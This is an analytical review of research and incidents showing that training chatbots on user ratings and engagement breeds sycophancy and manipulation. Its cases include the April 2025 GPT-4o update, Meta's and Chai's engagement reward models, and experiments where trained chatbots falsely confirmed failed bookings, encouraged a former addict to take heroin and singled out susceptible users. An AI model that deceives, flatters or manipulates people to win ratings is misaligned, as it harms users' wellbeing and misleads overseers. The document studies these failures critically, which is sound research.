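Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They used a classifier to find conversations that could leave users with distorted beliefs, make value judgments for them, or take over personal decisions. Fewer than 10% of the rated conversations fell into these categories. In all three, the share of thumbs-ups was higher than average.

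Ratings were still above average when a transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. They were far below average when it showed that a user had acted on Claude's words or judgments and the result was out of line with the user's own values, and these users often expressed regret. People seem to mark down harm when they notice it, but a user who has just accepted a flattering falsehood usually hasn't noticed, and gives the thumbs-up before any consequences appear.

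Sharma and colleagues also tested an ordinary Anthropic reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit this behavior, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select among them. Stronger selection did not change the share of problematic answers much. The reward model therefore seems to favor this behavior less than raw thumbs-up ratings do, although it was tested on artificial prompts and the users rated real conversations. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. Some of the behavior, such as writing every word of a message to a romantic partner, isn't sycophancy.

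User ratings may also lean toward agreement because a thumbs-up always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when that person also judges the answer. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater may know better.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a pattern that fits this conjecture but doesn't test it directly. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions, the preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8% when the stakes were low to 16.3% when they were high. Among the crowdworkers of HH-RLHF, who judged as if they were the user, it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. People may be most reluctant to hear a correction about things that matter to them, and paid workers imagining a problem would not feel that reluctance. A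 much better test would be to have strangers and the people who asked the questions rate the same answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updated the model every few months, typically by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

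Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reconstructed what happened next for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety. They then gave different versions to different users in an A/B test. A version called HH won. Users preferred its answers, and four employees said that users were also more likely to come back to it daily.

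Users' behavior therefore supplied part of the reward during the update's training and also helped OpenAI choose among the finished candidates. Choosing this way is a form of best-of-N selection, applied to whole models instead of answers. Removing the thumbs-up reward would not have removed users' influence on that choice.

Before the release, the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. According to a member of the team, HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says that some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal tests,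 but OpenAI's version makes the warning sound less clear.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in the trial liked the model. The company released the model despite testers' unease and later described this decision as "the wrong call."

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Complaints came at once. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe," and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI said that beyond flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, called GG, a process that took about a day.

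### How much the thumbs-up reward explains

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it said it believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback, which sometimes favors agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. This is the same mechanism as in the worked example, where flattery rose from 22% to 39% because the main reward lost strength. OpenAI added that users' stored memories could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

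Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams that examined HH decided they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, where it called its assessment early and said that each change may have played a part.

The episode shows that a leading company trained a widely used general assistant on users' reactions and that the resulting update was much more sycophantic. The update as a whole almost certainly caused the sycophancy, because users noticed it within days and restoring the old version reversed it. The evidence that the thumbs-up reward in particular caused it is weaker. Measuring that reward's effect would require comparing the update with a version trained with all the other changes but without the reward, and neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions such a version.

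The old version, GG, was also a poor baseline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it to avoid losing improvements in math, science and coding. A reward that first appeared in HH can't have caused GG's flattery. But OpenAI said in its first statement that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a normal part of how it teaches models to behave, so GG may have learned from them in some other form. If so, comparing HH with GG would understate how much users' reactions contributed. If GG's flattery came from ordinary raters instead, the rival explanation accounts for much of what people disliked that spring.

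### What happened in later models

OpenAI promised to let personality and behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It said it would revise its use of feedback to favor long-term satisfaction.

The most direct fix came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy, using conversations like those in ChatGPT, and made the score part of the training reward. Shapira and colleagues later analyzed a similar penalty, but OpenAI aimed to reduce sycophancy, not just stop it from growing. On a fixed set of conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers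 from the fast model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reported that the updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards for users in distress. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made tests of mental health and emotional reliance a standard part of its pre-release safety review.

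GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, which counts against the idea that sycophancy simply accumulates from one generation to the next. A company that measures sycophancy and penalizes it can reduce it considerably. However, the improvement doesn't show that GPT-5 inherited nothing. Its training data included information from users, and OpenAI doesn't say in the system card's account of the sycophancy fix whether thumbs-up ratings remained in the reward. If they did, GPT-5 might have scored even lower for sycophancy without them. A penalty also affects only what the scorer recognizes, so a model could stop calling bad ideas brilliant but still leave out objections that users would rather not hear.

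The April update can't show what happened to other companies' models either, because HH was ChatGPT's default for only a few days and produced little text that could have reached another model's training data. GG was the default before and after HH, and for much longer.

### How companies have used reactions since

OpenAI continued to train parts of ChatGPT on users' behavior. GPT-5 came with a router, a system that decides which model should answer each message. The company trained it continuously on signals that included which answers users preferred and when they switched models by hand. The router could learn to send people to whichever model pleases them most, though it can't learn to flatter them itself because it doesn't write the answers. If the models differed in sycophancy, the router could come to favor the more sycophantic ones.

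At Meta, the team behind the company's companion characters became more cautious about direct rewards than Han and colleagues had been. In their March 2026 paper, Nie and colleagues concluded that models predicting users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They gave four reasons:

- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team compared this with ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.
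- Users rarely reward a clarifying question but do reward the final answer, so the classifier favors long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions, and the classifier can learn to recognize the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer.
- The classifier pays too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

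The problem that produced "Bye! Sending Love!" also appears with the thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, a different button in a different product, so it is probably common to such ratings. Using the predictions only to help choose SFT answers, as Meta did with its characters, limits how far the next model can exploit the classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't remove the bias. Choosing the highest-scoring answer is best-of-N selection, which by the theorem still favors any trait that is more common among high-scoring answers.

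*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (September 2026) builds on Meta's work with hearts but predicts several user behaviors over different periods instead of a single reaction. This lets developers see which behavior a model has learned to exploit and count it against the model. In Meta's case, predicting when users were about to leave might have revealed the needless goodbyes. The method still depends on someone deciding which behaviors are good for the user.

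Anthropic also collects thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to post-training, alongside newer methods that use written principles. They discuss training reward models on users' ratings as a risk and don't present it as Anthropic's own practice.

These accounts mostly concern models from 2024 and 2025. Nie and colleagues published in 2026, but the model versions they evaluated had reached users by April 2025. OpenAI's router shows that at least one leading company was still learning from users after the GPT-4o episode. Only the companies know how much weight users' reactions carry in the rewards of the leading models of late 2026.

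## When training for approval produces manipulation

Training on hearts and thumbs-ups mostly changed how Meta's and OpenAI's chatbots talked. Both became warmer and more flattering, and Meta's also said goodbye more often. Flattery wins approval by telling people what they want to hear. A chatbot can also win approval by changing what a person believes or does before they rate it. This is closer to manipulation, which bypasses a person's judgment. Most of the evidence that training can produce this behavior comes from studies with simulated users, though researchers have also audited companion apps and run very large experiments on political persuasion.

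### Why a rating is worth influencing

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, however the behavior earned its reward. Suppose a chatbot gives answer $y$ to a person in state $s$, which covers their mood, beliefs and knowledge. The answer changes that state to $s'(s,y)$, and then the person rates the chatbot:

$$R(y) = \text{rating}\big(y,\; s'(s,y)\big)$$

A better answer can raise $R$, but so can an answer that leaves the person inclined to give higher ratings, and training on $R$ alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a restaurant booking fails. With invented numbers, a user who is told about the failure rates the chatbot 3 out of 10, while a user who is told that the table is booked rates it 9, because they won't learn the truth until they reach the restaurant. The lie earns six extra points, and no later step removes them. The chatbot can learn to lie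 this way without a plan, just by producing the lie by chance a few times.

Recommender systems raised the same problem earlier, and what they change is often a person's taste. Suppose a viewer at first watches 65% of a varied selection of videos and 50% of a one-sided political selection, but watches 90% of the one-sided selection after three weeks of seeing it. A recommender rewarded only for the first week does best by showing the varied selection. Over ten weeks, the varied selection earns 10 × 0.65 = 6.5, while the one-sided selection earns 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.8, so a recommender rewarded for the whole period does better by changing the viewer's taste.

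Micah Carroll and three colleagues modeled such induced preference shifts in 2022 so that designers could estimate and penalize them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans described a similar problem in 2023 as "user tampering." Williams and colleagues cite both papers as empirical demonstrations of the incentive, though both relied on simulated users. Chatbot training usually rewards behavior over much shorter periods than ten weeks, so there is less to gain from slowly changing someone's tastes, but a single message can still change what a person believes or hide what the chatbot has done.

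### Four jobs for a chatbot

To see whether a chatbot would learn such behavior, Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta assistant that already had safety training. They gave it four kinds of conversation:

- Therapy talk: the user wants the chatbot's blessing to give in to something harmful, such as gambling, theft or violence.
- Action advice: the user is unsure whether to try something risky, decides after reading the answer, and reports back.
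- Booking: the user asks for a reservation, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot can see the error.
- Political questions: the user asks for an opinion in words that give away their own.

Another language model simulated the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot on both using KTO, a method that, unlike DPO, doesn't need two answers to the same message. Then they repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

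Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In an extreme case of sycophancy, the chatbot in therapy talk told a chef with a past heroin overdose that a small hit before a food critic's visit was a great idea. The booking chatbot instead announced reservations that didn't exist. At other times it tried to talk users out of going, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In action advice, the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who took the risk came back happy and rated the rest of the conversation highly.

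The booking and advice results go beyond flattery because nobody wanted a false confirmation and the advice seekers hadn't made up their minds. Three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

### How the chatbot picked out susceptible users

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed users who rewarded such encouragement with users who punished it. Their average ratings in therapy talk show why a small susceptible minority is enough:

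| Chatbot | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained on susceptible users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

A chatbot that encouraged everybody would gain 4.3 points with each susceptible user and lose 5.4 with each of the others. Its overall rating would rise only if more than about 55% of users were susceptible. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can raise its rating whatever the share of susceptible users, because it can treat each group the way that group rates more highly. The chatbot in the last row did this, and its ratings rose with both groups.

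The chatbot relied on notes about each user, much like the memory feature of a commercial assistant. In one pair of conversations, the same restaurant owner described shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes recorded that he was open to criticism, the chatbot suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they recorded that he thought the chatbot was infallible, it told him that his wife needed to be more submissive.

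Notes like these make the task easy, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users susceptible. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to exploit that arbitrary difference even faster. With no notes and only subtle differences between the opening messages, it struggled to tell the groups apart in a single exchange, though a second exchange helped. In the hardest versions, about 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers did not test whether such faint cues would be enough when only 2% of users are susceptible.

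Targeting of this kind would also help to separate inheritance from the rival explanation, that people's ordinary liking for agreement is enough to produce manipulation. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. When users give the ratings, the model can learn about each of them from their messages and stored memories. If an assistant manipulated a recognizable minority and treated everyone else well, ordinary rater preferences would be a poor explanation.

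### Safeguards that failed and tests that missed it

Williams and colleagues added safety examples to every round of training, but even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy chatbot stayed nearly as harmful. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best, and filtering sometimes had perverse effects. In booking conversations, the filter could stop the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to catch. In therapy conversations, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through.

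Asking the chatbot to reason in writing before it answered didn't solve the problem either. The reasoning mostly justified whatever training had rewarded and almost never led the chatbot to reconsider.

Standard tests would have given a developer little warning. The researchers used two public tests of sycophancy, covering quiz answers and feedback on work such as poems, and one of toxic language. Several of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as the original. The therapy chatbot trained with safety examples scored better than the original, going from 0.14 to 0.06 on the quiz test and from 0.12 to 0.04 on toxicity, where lower is better. Yet most of its harmful behavior in therapy conversations remained. A company could therefore add a reward based on users' reactions, run a reasonable set of tests, and report in good faith that the chatbot's behavior had not changed.

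### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts

Competition for an audience creates a similar incentive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two texts, and GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who each chose the text they preferred. The first training method fine-tuned the model on the text the majority chose. The second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

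The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation in elections, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation on social media. These figures are easy to misread because the gains and harms are measured differently. The gains are margins in head-to-head contests against the untrained model, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of them instead of half. The increases in harm are relative to the starting rates, which were low.

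| Measure | Model and method | Before | After | Relative change | Change per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | +3 |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, majority choice | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | +13 |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | +31 |
| Social media disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% | −23 |

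A relative increase measures how much training changed a behavior compared with its starting level, while the absolute increase measures how many more readers would encounter it. Both matter, since 31 extra false posts per thousand would add up quickly on a large platform. But when the starting rate is small, almost any change looks large in relative terms. If Llama's rate had risen by the same 3.13 points from its starting level of 7.78%, the relative increase would have been 40%. Even after its 188.6% increase, Qwen produced less of this disinformation than Llama did after its decrease.

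Two of the abstract's three pairs of figures also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama trained on the majority's choice, which made 5.7% more misleading pitches. The 14.0% rise in misleading pitches comes from Llama trained with text feedback, which increased sales by 5.9%. In elections, the gain in vote share comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen. The social media figures come from a single model trained with one method.

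El and Zou counted a text as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. That is a serious error in news, but it may be carelessness more than an attempt to mislead. The researchers used GPT-4o to find such errors and had people check 20 examples for each measure. The people mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but 20 examples are too few to establish a precise error rate for something that occurs in about 2% to 8% of posts.

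The general pattern is better supported than the headline numbers, since harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The increase was less consistent when El and Zou replaced the characters with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models won by similar or larger margins, and misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Models could evidently win over this audience without inventing more numbers, so how much deception competition produces depends on what the audience rewards.

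### Whether the simulations are too easy

Real people might not respond as the simulated ones did. El and Zou tested this for sales by showing pairs of pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). That closely matches the simulation, but it shows only that the pitches appealed to people. The participants weren't spending their own money, and they couldn't complain later that a case described as silicone wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that such complaints from real customers might discourage invented claims.

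The simulations by Williams and colleagues were also artificial in that the booking tool always failed and the risky choices in action advice consistently turned out to be enjoyable. The researchers answer that only a few users need to give exploitable ratings for manipulation to emerge, as the 2% experiment showed. They also point to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF taught models to convince real human evaluators that wrong answers were right. That study supports the basic mechanism, but its stakes were lower and its evaluators were not ordinary users. The simulations show that simple training methods can produce models that find and exploit cases where a good rating doesn't mean a good outcome, though they can't measure how often this would happen with a commercial assistant.

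The other objection is that a model told to persuade will persuade, and this applies much more to El and Zou. They asked the models for a pitch that encouraged customers to buy, a compelling campaign speech, and a post aimed at getting the most likes. They also told the models to stay faithful to the source, so the extra falsehoods do count against the models. But the change was in how honestly the models carried out a persuasive task, and evidence of a persuasive disposition would have to come from tasks where nobody asked for persuasion. The booking chatbot comes much closer to that, since its job was to reserve a table and report the result.

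### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer evidence from real products, although their training is mostly hidden. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used GPT-4o to play a user in 1,200 short chats across six popular apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers sorted the apps' replies into tactics such as guilt ("I exist solely for you"), hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint.

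Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one such tactic. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used any. The users had asked only to leave, and the replies that used these tactics meet most definitions of manipulation.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who received an ordinary farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6, and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. They stayed out of curiosity and did not enjoy the chat any more than the others. Clingy and coercive replies also kept people typing, partly because those people were angry. In a sample of conversations that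 continued after a manipulative farewell, three quarters of participants said again that they were leaving, and a system that counts messages would record those replies as engagement.

In a further experiment with 1,137 people, role-played restraint raised the stated intention to quit the app from 46, the score after an ordinary farewell, to 74 on a 100-point scale. The teaser scored 43, about the same as the ordinary farewell. A company that tested farewells for both extra messages and lost customers would therefore probably keep the teaser. Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions, by contrast, learned to say goodbye too soon.

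None of this shows that engagement training produced the farewells, and the ranking of the apps fits that explanation badly. According to Williams and colleagues, few platforms are publicly known to optimize for user feedback, and the examples they cite include Chai and Replika. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, and the two apps with the highest rates weren't among those examples. Other causes are possible. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many different characters, some of them perhaps written to be possessive, and the researchers chose popular ones that appeared on the screen. A single line of instructions could also produce the same behavior. Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms that used such feedback, but a few cases don't establish the cause either.

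### Training a model to change minds

Studies of political persuasion have far larger samples of real people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models, all instructed to change the person's mind. *Science* published the study later that year.

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much an answer would change someone's opinion. They then had Llama models write at least 12 possible answers at each turn and send the one with the highest score. This raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The persuasion gain was smaller for commercial models, about 0.63 points. Because the reward was based on predicted belief change rather than clicks or approval, the result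 is only analogous to engagement training.

The false claims seem to have been a side effect of how the models persuaded people, which was mainly by giving them more information. When the models made more claims, they tended to get more of them wrong. Telling a large Llama model to invent facts made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Rewarding a model for changing minds can therefore make it less honest even when lying brings no advantage, because the reward doesn't penalize errors.

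Hackenburg and colleagues found a bigger difference between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. It is unclear whether users' ratings caused both this difference and the sycophancy of the update that OpenAI released a month after the March version. The company's training methods are not public, and people who want a chatbot to agree with them aren't obviously training it to change their minds.

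One of the study's null results matters more for inheritance. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive, and it made them more accurate. A student model learns in roughly the same way when it imitates an engagement-tuned teacher's answers. The skill did not carry over in this test, but every model already had instructions to persuade, and the test provides little evidence about habits such as flattery.

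*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reports that AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. Again, the advantage seems to have come from volume. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and the AI 294, and an AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. These systems were all instructed to persuade, so the results show how much influence a persuasive disposition could have, but not whether ordinary assistants have one.

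More intensive training can make deception much more common. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports on small Qwen3 models rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the models went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They also became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief." Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so tactics that worked on the stubborn listener can become part of its regular behavior. Hackenburg's team instead chose among 12 finished answers, which leaves the model unchanged.

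### Whether manipulation spreads to other tasks

A behavior learned in one task would matter more if it also appeared in others. Williams and colleagues tested each trained chatbot on all four kinds of conversation. The table gives average ratings from the simulated users. In the therapy conversations, all of these users were susceptible.

| Training task | Therapy talk | Booking | Action advice | Political questions |
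|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Therapy talk | 8.6 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Booking | 3.9 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Action advice | 5.7 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| Political questions | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

In these tasks, harmful answers were often the best way to get a high rating, though a high rating alone doesn't prove manipulation. The habits spread between tasks only in some directions. Training on action advice raised the booking score almost as much as training on booking did, and the researchers saw that chatbot lie consistently about reservations, which it had never been trained to make. The therapy chatbot did about as well at agreeing with political users as the chatbot trained on politics. But training on booking or politics had little effect on the other tasks. The therapy chatbot trained with only 2% susceptible users, arguably the most realistic of the group,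 showed no clear spread to the other three tasks.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* found that invented claims also spread beyond the training domain, though the model was still supposed to persuade in those settings. The chatbot's spread of deception from advice to booking is more worrying, because booking is a routine errand. However, that is only one result, from an 8-billion-parameter model, and the users in the booking task would still have rewarded the lie.

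## Whether reward models built on engagement are reused

The chatbots in the manipulation experiments learned from ratings of their own answers. A reward model can affect more models, because other teams can use it to train models, filter data, or label examples for a new reward model. They can also reuse only the labels it learned from. If a product's reward model gives flattering answers higher scores, any of this reuse could make a later general model flatter users too.

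Meta has described two engagement-based reward models for specialized products, one for ads and one for character chatbots. The maker of the companion app Chai has described another. Meta also trained its general assistant with a reward model based on heart reactions, but it built that model for the same assistant, so this was direct training, not reuse.

### Clicks on Facebook ads

Meta offers advertisers a tool in which a language model suggests variations of their ads and they choose which to run. Meta trained early versions of the model to imitate rewrites by a larger model and by contractors. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a version called AdLlama on clicks.

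The data came from older ads. Advertisers had often tested several human-written texts for one ad while keeping the image and audience the same, so a difference in click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) could be attributed to the text. Meta made about 7 million pairs from texts with at least 2,000 views and marked the text with the higher rate in each pair as preferred.

These labels are numerous but noisy. At a click-through rate of 3%, 2,000 views produce about 60 clicks, and two equally good texts would differ in clicks by about 14% on average by chance alone. This may help explain why the Bradley-Terry reward model picked the text with the higher rate only about 57% of the time on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

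Meta then used reinforcement learning to make the ad writer maximize

$$r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;-\; \alpha \,\text{length}(y)$$

where $x$ is the advertiser's text and $y$ the rewrite. The first two terms are the same as in ordinary RLHF. The last one penalizes long ads, because the model tended to write more and more. After a certain number of steps the reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The team therefore chose which checkpoint to use with the help of a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small round of human judgments.

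For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations. Meta's delivery system favors the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more of them to choose from. Jiang and colleagues say their reward leaves out creativity and adherence to the advertiser's instructions, among other things. They don't discuss accuracy, although El and Zou found that training models to win customers made misleading sales pitches somewhat more common.

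AdLlama started from Llama 2 Chat, a general assistant, so the documented transfer is from a general model to an ad product. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the same method for marketing emails, customer support, teaching materials and public health campaigns, but each would need new data. They don't describe anyone using the click-based reward model, or AdLlama itself, to train a general Llama model. The reward model would also seem poorly suited to that, because it learned to compare ads of 100 to 1,000 characters and nobody knows how it would score other kinds of text, such as an answer about tax law.

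### Chai's choice among four answers

Chai used a reward model to select its chatbot's answers without changing the chatbot's weights. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a version of the open 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that had been trained on novels and other literature. For each message, the chatbot wrote four answers. A much smaller reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

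The labels came from what users did next. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept the answer without asking for a different one, and a third predicted whether both would happen. Chai tried each on new users for thirty days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
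|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at getting users to return. "Engagement" can therefore refer to quite different training targets, and a later model trained with one of these reward models might learn to prolong conversations or might only learn to give fewer irritating answers.

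The abstract links conversations up to 70% longer to a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the reward model that produced that rise lengthened conversations by 16.8% in the same test. The paper has placeholders ("X%") for a few results, so its exact figures deserve some caution. Each group had at least 10,000 users, though, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

Irvine and colleagues also provide the best evidence that an engagement reward model works on a chatbot it wasn't built for. They tested theirs on Pygmalion, a separately tuned version of GPT-J. Pygmalion's conversations were 16% longer than those of Chai's own chatbot without a reward model, and 54% longer when Pygmalion used the reward model. The reward model helped Pygmalion about as much as it helped Chai's chatbot. This was a fairly easy test because both chatbots were built on GPT-J. Removing the reward model would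 have returned each chatbot to its old behavior.

Chai planned to go further by alternately fine-tuning the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations, which would have adjusted the chatbot's weights to fit users' preferences. The company also released its models, conversations and labels, so any developer could have done the same.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta's character chatbots are the closest of the three products to a general assistant. Nie and colleagues report 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, trained mainly on paid raters' rankings of how engaging the answers were. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people engaged) and 19.4% in depth (how much those people engaged).

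Some of the improvement came from features rather than the chatbot's manner. Adding images on request raised breadth by 1.7%. A further 2.1% came mainly from letting the chatbot send unrequested images, though that looks more like an attempt to get users' attention.

The twelfth version failed in the live test, where breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from users, the reward model scored the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, this win rate was only 43.7%. Emoji use also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot toward answers that the reward model gave high scores but couldn't score reliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

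The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer 72.5% of the time on the latest batch of past conversations in its training data, but 57.2% of the time on the next month's batch. On comparisons raters made during live chats, its accuracy on the next month's batch was 50.3%, no better than guessing. A reward model that loses this much accuracy in a month on the same product would be a poor guide for training a coding assistant. Teams therefore have more reason to reuse labels, or the instructions given to raters, than a finished reward model. However, an inaccurate reward model can pass on a bias if its mistakes tend to favor flattery.

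Reusing conversations as prompts can pass on a habit even when the reward model is not reused. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it could not reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the prompts, whose earlier turns already contained emojis for the chatbot to copy. A team that took only prompts from an engagement product, and scored the new answers with its own carefully built reward model, might still pick up some of the product's style.

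Llama 3.1 supplied the characters' starting weights, some of their supervised fine-tuning examples and some of their preference data. Nie and colleagues don't describe anything from the characters going back into Llama. There was a good reason not to reuse the weights, because the seventh version did worse than its starting model on a hard mathematics test (50.5%, down from 68.0%) and a programming test (66.6%, down from 86.0%). Preference data and conversations would be easier to reuse, but Nie and colleagues don't say whether another team did so.

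### The direction of the documented transfers

| Product | General model it started from | What engagement data changed | Documented return to a general model |
|---|---|---|---|
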